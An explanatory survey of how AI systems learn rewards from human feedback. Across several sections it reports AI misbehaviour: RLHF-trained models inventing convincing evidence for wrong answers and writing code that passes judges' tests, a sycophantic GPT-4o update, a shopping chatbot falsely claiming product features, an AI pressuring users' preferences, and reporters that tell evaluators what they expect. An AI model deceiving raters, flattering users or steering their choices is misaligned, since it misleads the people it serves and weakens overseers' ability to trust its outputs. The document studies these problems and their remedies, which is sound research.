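rating of o = Σ εᵢ(o) × wᵢ

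The learner has to know the features, their true amounts and the rater's beliefs about them. It can then recover R* if every possible trajectory's list of true amounts is a weighted sum of the lists of amounts that the rater has come to believe from observations. Applying the same weights to her ratings gives the trajectory's true value. A belief model that meets this condition is called *complete*.

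In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. If the stories are chosen well, her four ratings are enough to work out that she likes non-linear storytelling (+2) and scariness (+1) and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2). Three ratings would be enough if we already knew that her feelings about scariness and moral lessons were equal and opposite.

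In another example, a person who rates computer code never notices the security flaws in it. Her ratings contain no information about how much she minds such flaws, so a function that rewards such flaws fits her ratings perfectly. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a flaw solves the problem, even though she still overlooks the flaw in the original code. Designers can therefore use ratings that contain mistakes, as long as they know what the mistakes are and have some ratings in which each important feature affects what the rater believes.

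However, a small error in a rating can change the result a lot. Suppose the owner's belief about the firm's rooms is 78% instead of 50%, so that she rates them 8.24. The estimated gap between a clean room and hidden dirt is the difference in ratings divided by the difference in beliefs, 0.16 / 0.02 = 8. If she mistakenly types 8.14, the estimate rises to 13. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but how small the errors in the beliefs must be depends on how sensitive the calculation is.

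Few designers could write down a rater's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a richer model also works if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the rater's actual beliefs allow. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, since researchers have had some success in translating these into concepts that people recognise. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the AI model has a counterpart for each concept the rater uses. As with any reward computed from observations, knowing that hidden dirt is worth 2 helps only if something in the training data records that the robot hid it.

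All these methods assume that a rater's choices express a stable evaluation of what she thinks she saw. But in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of the preferences people had given when comparing unfamiliar texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that a single comparison is weak evidence of a firm opinion, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people may forget a considered choice between two similar texts.

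Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting a sixth to a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy on the standard test. With half the labels corrupted, choosing among several answers with the reward model was no better than choosing at random, although its scores for the chosen answers kept rising. Developers relying on the standard test might therefore not notice that their raters' choices had become unreliable.

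### Experiments with misled raters

Lang and colleagues leave out AIs that describe their own work to the rater, as chatbots do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes such descriptions more misleading. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program.

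Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Those judging answers could consult the story but had only three minutes. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers compared these judgements with the correct answers for 250 questions per task, before and after RLHF.

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

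| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in as much effort after the models were trained as before, using their full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and made fewer obvious contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests, even when it failed more of the official ones. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

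In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this might be the result of errors in the setup. They found that the training code had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), to fewer than 500. They estimated that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. The AI being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the AI could improve its score only by sounding right.

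Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The full stories therefore explain most of the improvement, but the original decline may also have depended on the older model or other details.

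Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation. That reasonably describes many human raters, but it doesn't explain why the AI should have been unable to read the story it was answering questions about. The original results show how people respond to models trained to sound right when they can't answer correctly, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the effect is absent either. They also found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but nobody has reported what happens when this is fixed.

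Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products. They distinguish paid annotators, who are supposed to follow instructions and check the work, from users, who may just click on what pleases them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

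Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

This is good evidence that approval from users can rise while a model becomes worse by its developer's own standards, but OpenAI didn't publish the size of the effect or test the new reward separately from the other changes. It also differs from the living room case, because users could read the full answers. But they couldn't see whether a business plan that the model praised would succeed, or what would happen if they acted on their anger. Some may also have enjoyed the praise without believing it, in which case the problem was that they rewarded it, rather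 than that they held a false belief.

### Asking again after the outcome

OpenAI said in an earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its community forum). One remedy is to ask people for ratings later. If the owner rates the room after she has moved the rug, hiding dirt earns the robot 2, so it does better by trying to clean.

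Waiting for real consequences can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. After a chatbot gives advice, a language model predicts what the user will do and how it will turn out, and the rater sees this prediction before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that the prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If the chatbot's claims about a product haven't influenced the predicting model, the chatbot can improve the predicted outcome only by leading the user to a better decision, not by exaggerating.

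The main test was a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, but the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 scored 0.8. A larger language model played the customer, predicted the outcomes and supplied the feedback.

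With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With feedback after the outcome, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with help from one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 immediately after deciding, and again once the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

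| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The difference between the chatbots comes from real people's decisions and is large enough to matter in practice. But the feedback used in training came from a language model, so the study doesn't measure how well people's own ratings would work as a training signal.

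The shop is also an easy case for the method, because the facts that mattered were in a table and were revealed immediately after the purchase. Even so, the participants learned only whether the product was suitable. Someone who had paid too much for a suitable television had no reason to lower the rating, although the true score was lower. Hindsight adds to what the rater observes, but an outcome she never discovers, such as the hospice robot's broken promise, still can't affect her rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations, with many stages and consequences far in the future, will need a more elaborate simulation.

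### Giving the rater help

Another response is to give the rater an assistant that improves her beliefs before she rates. Suppose this assistant is a second AI that inspects the living room and finds hidden dirt with probability d. The owner rates the room 2 if the assistant finds dirt, and still rates it 8.4 if it looks tidy and the assistant finds none. Hiding dirt then earns 8.4 − 6.4d and cleaning earns 5.04, so cleaning is the better policy once d exceeds about 53%. If the robot succeeds at cleaning 90% of the time instead of 60%, cleaning earns 7.56 and the assistant needs to catch only about 13% of hidden dirt.

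The assistant therefore doesn't have to catch everything, and it can be less reliable when the AI is good at doing the work honestly. This may be partly why the model that could read the whole story learned to answer correctly. But an AI that gets better at cleaning may also get better at hiding, so it isn't obvious whether greater capability makes the assistant's job easier.

Researchers have proposed several ways to help raters. In a critique, an AI points out flaws in another AI's work. In a debate, one AI might claim that the room is clean while its opponent tells the owner to look under the left corner of the rug. She then only has to check a specific claim and doesn't need to know where dirt could be hidden. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

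Competition between AIs can also lead each one to give the answer that the rater already expects. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studies this problem in a mathematical model of a person who compares two answers and wants to pick the better-informed system. The systems aren't trying to deceive her, but each is rewarded only if she selects it. The model has an equilibrium in which the way she selects removes the incentive to tell her what she expects. This requires her to choose strategically whom to reward, and it wouldn't work if the reward simply followed her belief about which system was better informed. The rater in Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't choose this way, and many paid annotators probably don't either.

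The most recent experiments train a critic alongside the AI it criticises. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) trains a critic, called a monitor, to read the complete record of an agent's work, including the steps that the evaluator doesn't see, and to describe any deception. A separate verifier compares the description with the record and gives the monitor +c for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there was none, and −c for a false or unsupported claim. The agent receives its usual reward minus λ times the monitor's score, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

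Li and colleagues prove that the agent's best policy is not to deceive if the verifier makes no mistakes and the expected penalty exceeds the extra overrating that deception brings. In the living room, the owner overrates hiding by 6.4 and underrates cleaning by 0.96, so the penalty would have to exceed 7.36. That is more than necessary, because hiding earns only 3.36 more than cleaning, and any penalty above that would make cleaning the better choice. The result still holds if the verifier makes some errors, provided that they are too small to make a false report score better than a true one and the penalty remains large enough.

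The experiments tested the method on role-playing, a search task and a simulated online shop, using language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In role-playing, the method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the best alternative. Success without deception was 15.3% higher than with the best alternative in the search task and 39.8% higher in the shop. The advantage remained when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent, which matters because people most want this kind of help with AIs that are more capable than any trusted assistant.

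Language models served as both monitor and verifier, so the experiments measure how well AIs can penalise other AIs, not how much a human rater's beliefs improve. The monitor also had a complete record to read, whereas a household robot might log "tidied the rug" without mentioning what was under it, leaving both the monitor and the owner with nothing to object to.

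## Values expressed in concepts that may not match the world

The owner would have rated her living room correctly if she could have seen under the rug. But a complete record of a world trajectory might list the position of every particle at every moment, while people care about things like friends, forests and fair trials. To rate such a record, the owner would need a rule for identifying these things from the particles' positions. Lang and Forré assumed that such a rule exists when they gave every trajectory a true amount of each feature a rater cares about.

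### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the lack of such a rule is the main conceptual barrier to alignment. His argument has four premises:

1. People care about the actual state of the world, not their estimates of it. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope that he has lived happily since. A forged letter from him would comfort her but wouldn't give her what she hopes for.
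2. Much of what people care about lies beyond anything they will ever observe. She may never find out what happened to her friend, and she also cares about strangers she will never meet.
3. People's values concern things like humans, trees and cars, which they infer from light and sound. These are *latent variables* in a person's world model, meaning quantities that the model contains but the senses don't report directly.
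4. A latent variable may correspond to nothing outside the model. Someone may want the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy when there are no ghosts.

Under the first premise, she wants the world itself to satisfy her values. Under the last two, her values apply to variables in her model, and the world may not contain those variables.

Wentworth states the problem for an idealised person who maximises expected utility. Her world model has latent variables X, and her utility function is u. She chooses the action with the highest expected u(X), calculated from her own beliefs. An AI has a different model, with variables Y. To pursue what she wants, it needs to evaluate u(g(Y)), where g is a function that converts its variables into hers. The pointers problem is to say which g, if any, is correct and what makes it correct.

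In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world about as high as one without the genocide. The pictures of other worlds include news photographs of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she objects to mass graves appearing in the news, and so favour worlds where nobody reports the killings.

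This case looks like the hidden dirt example, but Wentworth points out that calling her ranking a mistake assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because there has to be a real value for her estimate to be wrong about. That is easy to accept for genocide, which either is or isn't happening, but it is much less clear what it would mean to be wrong about a ghost's happiness.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank those. She would then have to predict their effects using her own model of the world, which may be inaccurate or lack the concepts needed to represent them. For example, a medieval farmer couldn't rank two genetic engineering projects.

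Her choices don't reveal the missing values either. Suppose her utility is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, where each term is one person's happiness. If a decision affects only X₃, she can make it by comparing values of f(X₃), without working out the total. She can therefore value the happiness of someone she has never thought about, but if nothing she does affects that person, her choices contain no evidence that she values it.

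If the AI plans with the human's model of the world, it inherits her errors, but if it uses a better model, her variables may not be defined there. Wentworth thinks some concepts carry over to a better model. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others. "Ghost" probably has no such referent. The hardest concepts to translate are those in between.

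### Depression and ghosts

In a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem* (2021), Abram Demski separates several difficulties that readers had conflated. People lack the processing power to evaluate options well by their own standards. Designers can't write down human values in full, so they need a compact specification from which an AI can learn the rest. Behaviour doesn't determine values, even given a preference for simple explanations, because the same behaviour can fit opposite values. An AI that is still learning people's values may have an incentive to make those values easier to satisfy.

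Wentworth's main subject is a different problem, which Demski calls *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Even if designers extracted a person's values perfectly, an AI with a different ontology from that person's wouldn't automatically be able to act on them.

Demski uses depression as an example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, the first model needs five links, one from the hidden condition to each symptom. The second may need ten, one for each pair of symptoms. The first model is simpler and more convenient, but that doesn't show that the hidden condition exists.

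Suppose an AI uses the more detailed model, and people who can think only in terms of the simpler one ask it to eliminate depression. It shouldn't just convince them that depression is gone. It also shouldn't adopt their model, because it would then treat patients less effectively. If it translated their request into its own model by counting anyone with at least three of the five symptoms as depressed, it would get full credit for removing one symptom from a patient with three, and none for removing two from a patient with five.

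Demski doubts that the most faithful translation is the right target, because there may be no good translation. He proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using whatever models *they* would regard as tracking what they care about. Someone can trust an outstanding psychiatrist's estimate of depression over her own because she believes it is more accurate. She wants the AI's estimate to track the truth, as she understands it. If the AI aimed to match her own estimate instead, it could succeed by fooling her.

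This explains how a person can sensibly defer to a model she doesn't understand. But she still needs true beliefs about which experts are reliable, and an AI might influence those beliefs too.

Demski also develops the ghost example by imagining a community that explains honesty, diligence and the ban on murdering relatives by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts. If its members learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained through ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have held anyway. An AI could perhaps predict their reaction, but they might not trust that reaction themselves without more careful thought.

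One commenter replied that this isn't very worrying, because most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will still protect her family. That is a good answer for a belief that few of a person's values depend on, but a weaker one for a concept that nearly all of them involve, such as "person" or "happy".

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

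The same mismatch can arise within a single AI that improves its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an AI that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

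De Blanc's solution is a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state s, φ gives a probability to every old state, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities:

U′(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × U(old state)

To find φ, he also introduces a map in the other direction and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. If the AI converts a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and converts the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as if it had predicted the effect in the original model. The two models should also predict similar observations.

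He tested this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, then discovers the corridor has five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table shows the map his program found, with probabilities rounded. In his example, only the right end has value. The last column applies the same map to an AI that valued each step to the right equally.

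| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step was worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The method gives the obvious answer for de Blanc's goal, which is to stand at the right end, but it changes the other goal in a way that nothing in that goal justifies. In the old corridor, the AI was indifferent between cell 2 and a coin toss between cells 1 and 3. In the new one, it prefers cell 2, which is worth 1, to the coin toss, which is worth 0.75. We could instead space the five utilities evenly from 0 to 3, or keep adding 1 per step and end at 4, and the old goal doesn't determine which is right.

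The method gives stranger results when an old distinction disappears. Suppose the old model contains a ghost that is either happy, with utility 1, or unhappy, with utility 0, and both look the same to the AI. The new model has a single state and no ghost. Let p be the probability with which φ maps that state to "happy". If the only action is to wait, which leaves the ghost as it was, de Blanc's formula minimises

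−ln p − ln(1 − p)

so p is 0.5, and the ghostless world has a utility of 0.5. If the old model also includes an offering that always makes the ghost happy, the formula adds −2 ln p, and the utility rises to 0.75. A ghostless world is therefore worth more if the AI used to believe in offerings.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. His search found several locally best maps, and he reported the best from ten runs. The method also assumes that the AI's sensors and motors stay the same. Its main limitation is that it matches states by how they behave, but they may have been valuable for other reasons. If a new model splits "asleep" into two states that behave identically, both get the same utility, even if people would care about the difference once they knew of it.

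Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, considers Wentworth's problem important but very similar to de Blanc's. She thinks it leaves out the fact that people learn, so they don't have one fixed world model. She suggests defining a person's utility on a loose framework that leaves most facts about the world open. Every detailed hypothesis the person might come to believe then includes a map from its own states to the framework. The person's utility is therefore already defined under each hypothesis and doesn't have to be translated after a discovery.

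Suppose the framework specifies only that some things are alive. One hypothesis explains life by a vital spirit and another by chemistry, and each specifies which of its states count as alive. A person who values living things can then change her mind about biology without losing her values. But the chemical hypothesis must also specify whether viruses count as alive, and the framework doesn't determine the answer. In Kosoy's proposal, the framework can't change, so designers would have to get the basic concepts right at the start. She acknowledges that the approach leaves many questions open, including what an AI can learn when observation can't distinguish between two hypotheses.

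### Asking an AI what it has worked out

If an AI's model contains facts that people would want to know, they could try asking the AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to train an AI to answer honestly. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and actuators. A predictor takes camera images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record. The system searches for actions whose predicted videos people judge to look good.

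The search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its internal calculations. The researchers add a *reporter*, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer.

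Two different reporters fit these data. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor's model implies about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

| What happens | Is it in the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
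| A thief carries it past the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get every training question right, so their scores don't favour the direct translator. Mistakes in the data can favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 situations, the direct translator matches 990 labels, while the human simulator can match all 1,000.

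Christiano and colleagues looked for solutions through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it could fail. One proposal is to have a person tamper with the vault in ways that would fool other people and label the results. Training on those labels penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an unusually thorough person who checks for every trick people could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering based on physics nobody understands.

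People could also use AI assistants to improve their understanding, or even adopt the model that predicts best, but that model might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. They would then have excellent predictions but no way to find in them what they wanted to protect, which is the pointers problem again.

Another approach is to penalise complexity. This might favour the direct translator, which only has to locate a few concepts, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. However, the translator becomes more complex the less the predictor's model resembles human concepts. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator can find the diamond by searching those positions. If the predictor tracks quantum fields, the translator needs many more steps, while a simulation of human reasoning stays the same size.

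These counterexamples show that the methods could fail, not that they usually would. The researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wanted a method that works in the worst case. Soon after the report, ARC invited outside solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which described the problem as unsolved by that standard.

### Where the research stands

In a June 2026 proof, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which is the AI's best guess. They show that rewarding true answers can favour honesty when the AI is capable and has enough information. But if the evaluator is always right during training and sometimes wrong elsewhere, training may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator, provided the training method does not favour any of the AIs that do equally well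 in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will simulate the evaluator.

The result essentially generalises the SmartVault counterexample. It shows that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee avoiding the bad outcome, but it doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. It doesn't cover training methods that favour certain internal mechanisms. Friedl and colleagues suggest using tools that interpret an AI's internals to provide feedback.

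Other recent work tries to extract information that a language model already has. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025) trains models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they know it. It then tests ways of uncovering the fact, including tools that examine the model's internal states, and offers the models as a public benchmark. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that their developers censored, so the researchers don't have to plant the secrets. Its methods include probes, simple classifiers that try to detect truthfulness from a model's internal activity.

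*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This might help the model extend the pattern from weak evaluators to better ones. But nobody can supply examples from the ideal evaluator, so the training data are still consistent with more than one idea of what that evaluator would approve.

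The benchmarks are useful because researchers can check the answers, but for the same reason they don't test the hardest part of Wentworth's problem. The researchers and the model both have the concept of a secret word, and the only difficulty is getting the model to reveal it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI agree on which variables exist. They note that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer. Methods for uncovering hidden facts have therefore developed further than methods for translating concepts that people and the AI don't share.

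### Would the programs be conscious?

The hardest case is Towards_Keeperhood's question about filling the universe with computers that run a certain kind of program. Suppose the programs simulate people who lead interesting lives and report that they are happy. An AI could tell us every step of the computation, but most people would still want to know whether anyone in the simulation is conscious, and they may not be able to say what would answer that question.

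Even "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", which introduced the SmartVault example, sets this kind of question aside. It considers only straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, though it argues that such answers may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very capable AI. A perfect direct translator could report where the diamond is, but it could report whether the programs are conscious only if something in the AI's model corresponded to "conscious".

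Suppose designers have to choose between running the programs, building hospitals and doing nothing, with these values:

| Plan | If the programs are conscious | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Run the programs | 100 | −10 |
| Build hospitals | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

There may be a fact about consciousness that people don't yet know. The word "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew chemistry, and "conscious" may likewise refer to something definite. If so, R* has a correct value for every plan, and the designers can treat their ignorance like any other uncertainty. If they think there is a 30% chance that the programs are conscious, running them has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23, which is better than the 10 from hospitals. Finding out first would raise the expected value to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37, so learning the answer would be worth up to 14.

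The concept may instead be indeterminate. A more accurate theory might offer two replacements for "conscious", one based on how a system processes information and the other on its physical make-up. The two might agree about every human and animal that people have ever judged, but disagree about the programs. The two columns would then represent equally acceptable ways of making the old concept precise. Building hospitals is better than doing nothing in both columns, but there would be no fact about whether running the programs is better than building hospitals. The designers could give the columns weights of 30% and 70%, but they would be deciding how much each concept should count, and no experiment could show that the weights were wrong.

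The answer may also depend on what people would come to care about if they understood more. Suppose a woman who weighs 80 kg wants to lose weight and has never distinguished weight from mass. On the Moon, her bathroom scales would read about 13 kg. Nothing she had said on Earth would settle whether that counts as success, but she would see at once that she had wanted to lose body fat. Towards_Keeperhood suggests that people might similarly learn a deeper theory of consciousness and recognise what they had cared about all along.

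In that case, R* has no settled value for the programs until someone specifies how people should reflect, and different ways of reflecting might lead to different answers. Besides translating between its concepts and ours, the AI would have to extend people's values as they would if they learned the new theory. Towards_Keeperhood expects this to be much harder to specify than the translation.

A rater who says "I don't know yet" gives the same feedback in three cases that call for different responses. If there is an unknown fact, the AI should help people discover it. If the concept is indeterminate, people have to decide what to value. If the answer depends on reflection, they need time to think before anyone builds the computers. A rater can't even say "I don't know" about values she hasn't yet recognised, because she has no words for them.

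## Whether feedback reveals what people want or decides it

Suppose a rater who said "I don't know yet" thinks it over and gives an answer. Her answer may report something that was already true, or it may settle a question that was open until then, as parents settle their baby's name by choosing one. On the *evidence view*, feedback gives the AI evidence about a standard that exists independently of the feedback, whereas on the *decision view*, the feedback itself makes an outcome right.

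The choice between these views changes what an AI gains by pressuring people. Suppose an AI is buying a home for Marta, who is retiring, and thinks a flat and a cottage are equally likely to suit her. Good flats are plentiful and good cottages are rare, so the best flat is worth 10 if a flat suits her, and the best cottage is worth 4 if a cottage does. The wrong kind of home is worth 0. The AI can ask a neutral question, which she will answer correctly, or it can press her until she says "flat", whichever would suit her.

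| What the AI does | Expected reward, evidence view | Expected reward, decision view |
|---|---|---|
| Asks neutrally | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 7 |
| Presses her to say "flat" | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 |

On the evidence view, pressure on Marta destroys the information the AI needs, so the flat it buys is the wrong home half the time. Pressure succeeds on the decision view, because a flat becomes the right home once she asks for one. This problem would remain even if the AI could never deceive her about the facts, since she has no false beliefs about either home.

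*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives a similar example. A user asks an AI to book a table at a restaurant that turns out to be full. Instead of saying so, the AI persuades the user to want a different restaurant, books a table there and gets a thumbs up.

A defender of the decision view can reply that an answer given under pressure doesn't count, just as a contract signed under threat isn't binding. This seems right for a choice like donating a kidney, where only the donor's free consent could make the operation acceptable. But the AI then needs a test for which influences invalidate an answer. The person's approval afterwards can't be that test, because the AI can influence her approval too.

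### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the evidence view into a mathematical model, now often called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a fixed parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human can see θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

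In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would conclude that she clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's, so she has a reason to teach the robot as well as to act on her preferences.

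The robot has a reason to learn from her but no reason to pressure her, because it can't change θ and would learn nothing from her choice if it forced her to make staples.

This good behaviour follows from the assumption that the robot already aims to maximise whatever reward θ describes. Ngo objects to this in Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He calls uncertainty about what people want an "intermediate problem". The fundamental problem, he says, is which signal points the AI at human preferences to begin with, and he asks what assistance games add to rewarding an AI for doing well and penalising it for doing badly. One possible answer is a model of how people's choices depend on their preferences. But most of the models he has seen are very simple, such as one where people choose the best option with some random error, and he doesn't think they can help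 that much.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) had already relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally and presented a method that solves larger games. This answers part of the complaint about simple models, but the human in the model still knows exactly what she wants, and the robot still tries from the start to provide it.

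Before Ngo objected, Filan had described the case for assistance games, which is that learning the human's goal helps the AI achieve it. This holds for an AI that is trying to achieve the human's goal, but Ngo is asking how to build such an AI.

Dragan, a co-author of the original paper, comes closest to a reply, though she wasn't answering Ngo. She argues that an AI should consider a full range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one best guess. Suppose users have liked answers with a few emojis, which earn a reward of 1, but the AI has never tried using many, which could earn 5 or −20 with equal probability. An AI that guesses 5 will fill its answers with emojis, while one that considers both possibilities expects −7.5 from using many and keeps to a few.

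Dragan adds that uncertainty doesn't help if the feedback is systematically biased, because the AI will still infer the wrong thing. She also expects capable models to know what people would disapprove of, but says that developers have no way to extract this knowledge and make it the target of training. She thus largely concedes Ngo's point that assistance games describe an objective that would give an AI good incentives, but don't explain how to give it that objective.

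### How an AI can steer what it learns

An AI that learns its reward function while also acting on it may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability after every complete history h. They distinguish two properties that such a rule can have:

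- *Uninfluenceable*: the correct reward function depends only on the environment μ, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the AI is in. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments.
- *Unriggable*: no policy changes the average reward function that the AI expects to end up with, where the average weights each candidate by its probability. If some policy does change it, the process is *riggable*.

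Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the "banker" reward function gives a reward of 10 and the "doctor" function gives 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either function.

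| Action | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function the answer selects | Score the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father scores higher by both reward functions. It can predict both answers, but under its rule, whichever answer it hears counts as a discovery, so it asks the parent whose answer will give it the higher score. An AI that presses Marta to say "flat" does the same thing.

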